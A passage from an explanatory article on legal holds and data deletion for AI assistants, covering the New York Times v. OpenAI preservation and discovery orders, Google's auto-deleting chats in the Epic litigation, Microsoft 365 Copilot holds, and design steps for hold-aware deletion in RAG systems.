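The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other news organisations followed. They allege that the companies copied their articles to train models and that ChatGPT reproduces some of the text in its answers. They wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence of how often this happens, but OpenAI was permanently deleting chats that users had removed or held in Temporary Chat mode.

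In January 2025, Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling disputes over evidence, refused to order OpenAI to keep everything. She asked whether the company could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. When the news organisations raised the matter again in May, OpenAI still hadn't told her whether it would take such steps without an order. On 13 May, her *Order* (Wang, 2025) directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order covered chats that OpenAI would have deleted at a user's request or because a privacy law required it.

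OpenAI's chief operating officer, Lightcap (2025), in *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands*, listed the customers affected.

| Service | Did OpenAI have to keep deleted content? |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team | Yes |
| API, which developers use to build their own products | Yes, unless the customer had a zero-retention agreement |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | No |
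| API with zero data retention | No, because OpenAI stored no prompts or answers |

Judge Wang clarified at a hearing on 27 May that her preservation order excluded enterprise customers, but another judge could decide differently. Customers with zero retention had better protection because OpenAI held no data of theirs that a court could order it to keep.

The API row matters for companies that build their own RAG assistants because OpenAI preserved prompts as well as answers, and a RAG prompt contains the retrieved passages. If the building firm's assistant had used the ordinary API that summer, OpenAI could have kept the text about Pike's operation because of a lawsuit that involved neither her nor the firm.

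### Would the deleted chats have changed the evidence?

OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider, and on 3 June it took its objection to the district judge, Sidney Stein. OpenAI (2025) argued that it already kept tens of billions of chats, more than enough for a representative sample. The news organisations' theory was that infringing users would delete their chats to hide the evidence, which OpenAI called speculation. It also argued that keeping the deleted chats would require costly engineering work and break its promises to users. It said The Times had known about its deletion practices since February 2024 but had waited ten months to object.

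To explain her concern, Wang had already described a hypothetical user who gets round the newspaper's paywall through ChatGPT, hears about the case and asks OpenAI to delete everything. On 16 May, she refused to reconsider and noted in a second *Order* that OpenAI hadn't answered this point (Wang, 2025).

The disagreement is about sampling bias. Let δ be the share of chats that users delete, a the share of retained chats that reproduce an article, and b the same share among deleted chats. The true rate is

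r = (1 − δ)a + δb.

Let δ be the fraction of chats that users delete, and let a and b be the fractions of retained and deleted chats that reproduce an article. A sample of retained chats estimates a, which differs from the true rate by δ(b − a), however large the sample is. For example, if users delete 10% of chats, and 0.006% of retained chats but 0.06% of deleted chats reproduce an article, the true rate is 0.0114%. Even a perfect sample of retained chats would give only about half that rate. If a and b are equal, this error is zero and OpenAI is right that the deleted chats add nothing.

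Neither side had measured b. According to OpenAI, the news organisations implicitly conceded that at least 99.994% of the data they wanted kept was irrelevant to their claims. That still leaves up to 600,000 relevant chats in every ten billion. OpenAI proposed a way to compare deleted and retained chats, and Wang endorsed it on 27 May but left her order in force. OpenAI later ran a sampling exercise, but the result is redacted in the public court papers.

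OpenAI's objection was stronger for the API, because API customers can't choose individual logs to delete and so can't bias a sample in this way. But OpenAI normally deletes API logs after 30 days, so without the order there would soon have been nothing to sample. OpenAI argued separately that API logs had no bearing on the newspapers' claims.

Stein upheld the order on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they might be infringing copyright.

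### What remained after September 2025

OpenAI and the news organisations later agreed to end the general duty, and the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended it as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the chats it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The document doesn't explain the exception, but European privacy law is the likely reason. OpenAI also agreed to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to a list of websites, wherever those accounts were. The agreement didn't change either side's duties under Rule 37(e).

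In an update that October, Lightcap described the remaining material as data from April to September 2025. It probably starts before the May order because chats deleted in late April were still within OpenAI's normal 30-day retention period. A user in Chicago who deleted a chat on 20 April could have expected it to be erased by 20 May. Instead, OpenAI moved such chats to a separate system that only a small, audited legal and security team could open. Neither the agreement nor the update gives a date for their deletion.

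OpenAI had told users that legal duties could delay deletion, so keeping the chats didn't contradict its written terms. But few users would have expected the exception to cover nearly everyone on the consumer service for more than four months. An operator could make its deletion promise more useful by also saying that it will stop using data under a legal hold, restrict who can open it, and delete it within a stated period after the hold ends.

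### Twenty million chats for the other side

The news organisations also wanted to read chats, and this dispute was mainly about chats that OpenAI had retained in the normal way. They first asked for 120 million from December 2022 to November 2024, then accepted OpenAI's proposal of 20 million as a first step, but OpenAI later resisted handing over the full sample. On 7 November 2025, Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million after removing identifying details, as Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025). She rejected OpenAI's proposal to search the logs and produce only chats that involved the plaintiffs' work, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

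After Wang refused to reconsider, OpenAI (2025) told Stein that disclosure on this scale was incompatible with the requirement that evidence-gathering be proportionate. The News Plaintiffs (2025) had called OpenAI's privacy concern a pretext. Stein upheld Wang's orders on 5 January 2026. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) reports that he found she had adequately balanced users' privacy against the relevance of the chats.

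In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it installed a filter against reproducing protected text (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). Wang postponed a decision on sanctions.

In a full sanctions motion filed on 9 July, the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI continued to delete chats after the May 2025 order, including about 5% of those chosen for the 20 million sample. OpenAI replaced these and another 731,402 chats, attributing the latter to a processing error. The motion gives the total replaced as 10%, although the two figures add up to just under 9%. The plaintiffs also accuse OpenAI of misleading the court about its ability to search its logs, and of compressing tens of billions of chats so that nobody could search them.

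These are one side's allegations, and the public version of the motion blacks out much of the testimony behind them. OpenAI replied in August that the news organisations were trying to "rewrite history" and wanted an "end run around proving their case" (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’*, 2026). It also described its conduct as routine in such heavily contested cases (Mealey's, *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion*, 2026). No ruling on the motion appears to have been published. The main copyright questions were still undecided in early November (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

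If the allegation about the sample is correct, any operator could make the same mistake. Choosing a record as evidence doesn't stop a deletion job that is already waiting to run, so the system has to place a hold on each record at the moment it is chosen.

### Google's disappearing chats

In litigation over its Play app store, Google let automatic deletion continue despite a duty to preserve evidence. Its internal chat service deleted one-to-one messages after 24 hours unless an employee turned history on. After Epic Games and others sued in 2020, Google told the employees concerned to preserve relevant chats but let each of them decide which chats were relevant. It could have turned history on centrally for all of them.

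In March 2023, Judge James Donato found that Google had failed to take reasonable steps to preserve the chats and had intended to keep them out of the litigation. He ordered it to pay the other side's legal costs on the issue. At the Epic trial later that year, he told jurors they could infer that the lost chats would have been unfavourable to Google, which lost the case. In the government's case over Google's search business, Judge Amit Mehta criticised the same practice in 2024 but imposed no sanctions, because they wouldn't have changed his decision on liability.

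Several of an assistant's data stores automatically delete their contents after a short time. If cached answers expire after 24 hours and the legal department takes two days to define a hold, every cached answer from the day the lawyer's letter arrived will be gone. The firm should therefore pause automatic deletion first and then decide what is relevant. The pause should be short because it also delays deletions unrelated to the case.

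### A hold that takes the memo out of search

The held copy of the memo has to survive unaltered, but the assistant doesn't need to search it. The firm could handle Kerr's claim and Pike's erasure request together like this:

1. The legal team opens a hold, and the system pauses automatic deletion in caches, chat histories, logs and backups.
2. The system copies the relevant material to a separate preserved store. This includes the memo and its versions, the chunk text, the permissions at the time, and any saved answers that drew on it.
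3. It reads the copies back and checks their hashes against the originals.
4. Normal deletion resumes everywhere outside the preserved store.
5. The system removes the memo and everything derived from it from the live index, caches and assistant memory, and adds the preserved copy to a deletion queue.
6. When the last hold on the memo ends, the queue deletes that copy.

Copying the memo before removing it from the index protects the evidence if the system crashes between the two steps. The crash leaves the firm with an extra copy to clean up. If the system removed the memo first, a crash could destroy the only copy.

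Step 6 needs a list of holds for each document. Let H(d) be the set of holds on document d, and let q(d) be 1 if someone has requested its deletion or its retention period has ended. The queue deletes the preserved copy only when

q(d) = 1 and H(d) = ∅.

With a simple yes-or-no flag, the end of Kerr's case could release a memo that the firm also needed for a tax inquiry.

The assistant's own account should have no permission to read the store of documents preserved under a legal hold. Lawyers can search that store with a separate tool that records each access. Soft-deleting a held memo, which marks it as deleted but leaves it in the live index, would be a poor substitute. A search that omitted the filter for deleted documents would expose the memo to the assistant again, and the next index rebuild could destroy it.

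The firm should also keep the original unredacted and redact only the copy it gives to Kerr. OpenAI's first version of the 20 million sample contained 19 billion redactions, and Wang called it "unusable", according to the News Plaintiffs. OpenAI could produce a more readable version five weeks later because it still had the underlying text.

### Holds in Microsoft 365

Microsoft's documentation describes a similar arrangement for Microsoft 365 Copilot, except that the held copies stay close to the originals.

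| | Copilot chats | SharePoint and OneDrive files |
|---|---|---|
| When Microsoft keeps a held copy | The user deletes the chat, or its retention period ends | Someone edits or deletes the file |
| Where it lies | A hidden folder in the user's mailbox | The "Preservation Hold library" of the same site |
| Who can find it | Staff with eDiscovery tools, which search for legal evidence | Staff with eDiscovery tools, and site administrators |
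| What happens after release | A 30-day delay, then a periodic clean-up | A 30-day delay, then a periodic clean-up |

A Microsoft hold preserves a file but doesn't hide it, so Copilot can still use the memo to answer the director while the memo remains in its folder. To meet Pike's request, the firm would have to delete the memo normally and rely on the hold to keep a copy. It should then ask Copilot about the memo from a site administrator's account, since administrators can open the library where that copy is stored.

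These holds cover Microsoft's own stores. If the firm also runs a separate assistant with its own vector index, the holds don't stop that assistant's caches and logs from expiring, so the firm needs to apply its hold there as well.

### Past search results as evidence

Sometimes the memo alone isn't enough. Suppose the director refused Kerr extra pay after the assistant answered that Kerr was covering for only two weeks. The court may need to know which passages the assistant retrieved that day. Asking the same question again wouldn't settle this, because the documents, permissions and embedding model may have changed.

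The copyright case has a similar problem. The news organisations also complain about answers that ChatGPT based on articles it had fetched from the web. They call the sample of 20 million chats their main evidence of this, because the 88 million older logs contain no such answers. If they are right, losing chats from the sample did more damage than the percentage lost suggests.

For each relevant answer, the firm should preserve the question, the time, the user, the full text of the retrieved passages, the model version and the answer. The firm needs a snapshot of the whole index only if the dispute is about the search itself, such as whether Kerr could have found a document. That snapshot would also hold data about everyone else in the firm.

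Saving the passages used for each answer takes little storage. Five passages of 2,000 characters take about 10 KB, so 1,000 answers a day add up to less than 4 GB a year. But each saved passage is another copy that the firm may have to erase. The duty to preserve covers material that exists, so the firm doesn't have to log every passage in case someone sues. As a compromise, Microsoft offers a retention label that can keep the version of a file that a Copilot conversation referred to.

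### Keys that unlock held data

Cryptographic erasure can destroy evidence in every backup at once, because it works by destroying the only key. If the firm gives each user a key, closing the head of personnel's account could trigger an automatic job that destroys that key and makes the held memo unreadable. The key service therefore has to check for holds before it destroys any key.

The firm could have its legal team keep the memo's old key. That preserves the evidence, but anyone who obtains the key can read every old copy of the memo. A better method is to decrypt the memo, encrypt the preserved copy with a new key, check that it opens, and then destroy the old key. Only the preserved copy then remains readable, and the copies in the live index and old backups do not.

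When a log is protected by a chain of keys, moving the chain forward makes every older entry unreadable, so the system must first copy out any entries under legal hold. The new key also needs its own backup.

### Showing that deletion has resumed

When a hold ends, people who asked for deletion can't check whether it happened. OpenAI announced the end of its general duty to keep deleted chats, but it doesn't appear to have published evidence that it deleted the European chats that the agreement released from the hold.

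When a hold is released, an operator can start by counting the items waiting in the deletion queue. Each should later be deleted, under another hold or listed as failed. If the queue held 1,200 items and the system reports 1,150 deletions and 48 other holds, someone has to find the remaining two. An auditor should then search the preserved store and its backups for a random sample of the deleted items. The operator can also rehearse the hold, the deletion request and the release with an invented document.

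The deadline has to include any delay after the hold ends. If the firm ends the hold on 1 March, and its system waits 30 days before deleting the memo and keeps backups for 180 more, the last copy may survive until 27 September. If the firm had restricted Kerr's data at his request, the GDPR would also require it to tell him before lifting the restriction.

The firm's deletion queue does not cover copies it has given to Kerr's lawyers, expert witnesses or the court. Courts often require the parties to return or destroy confidential material when a case ends, so the firm should ask for such a term before handing anything over, and for written confirmation afterwards. Similarly, if a user today deletes one of the 20 million ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI can remove its own copy, but the news organisations still have theirs.
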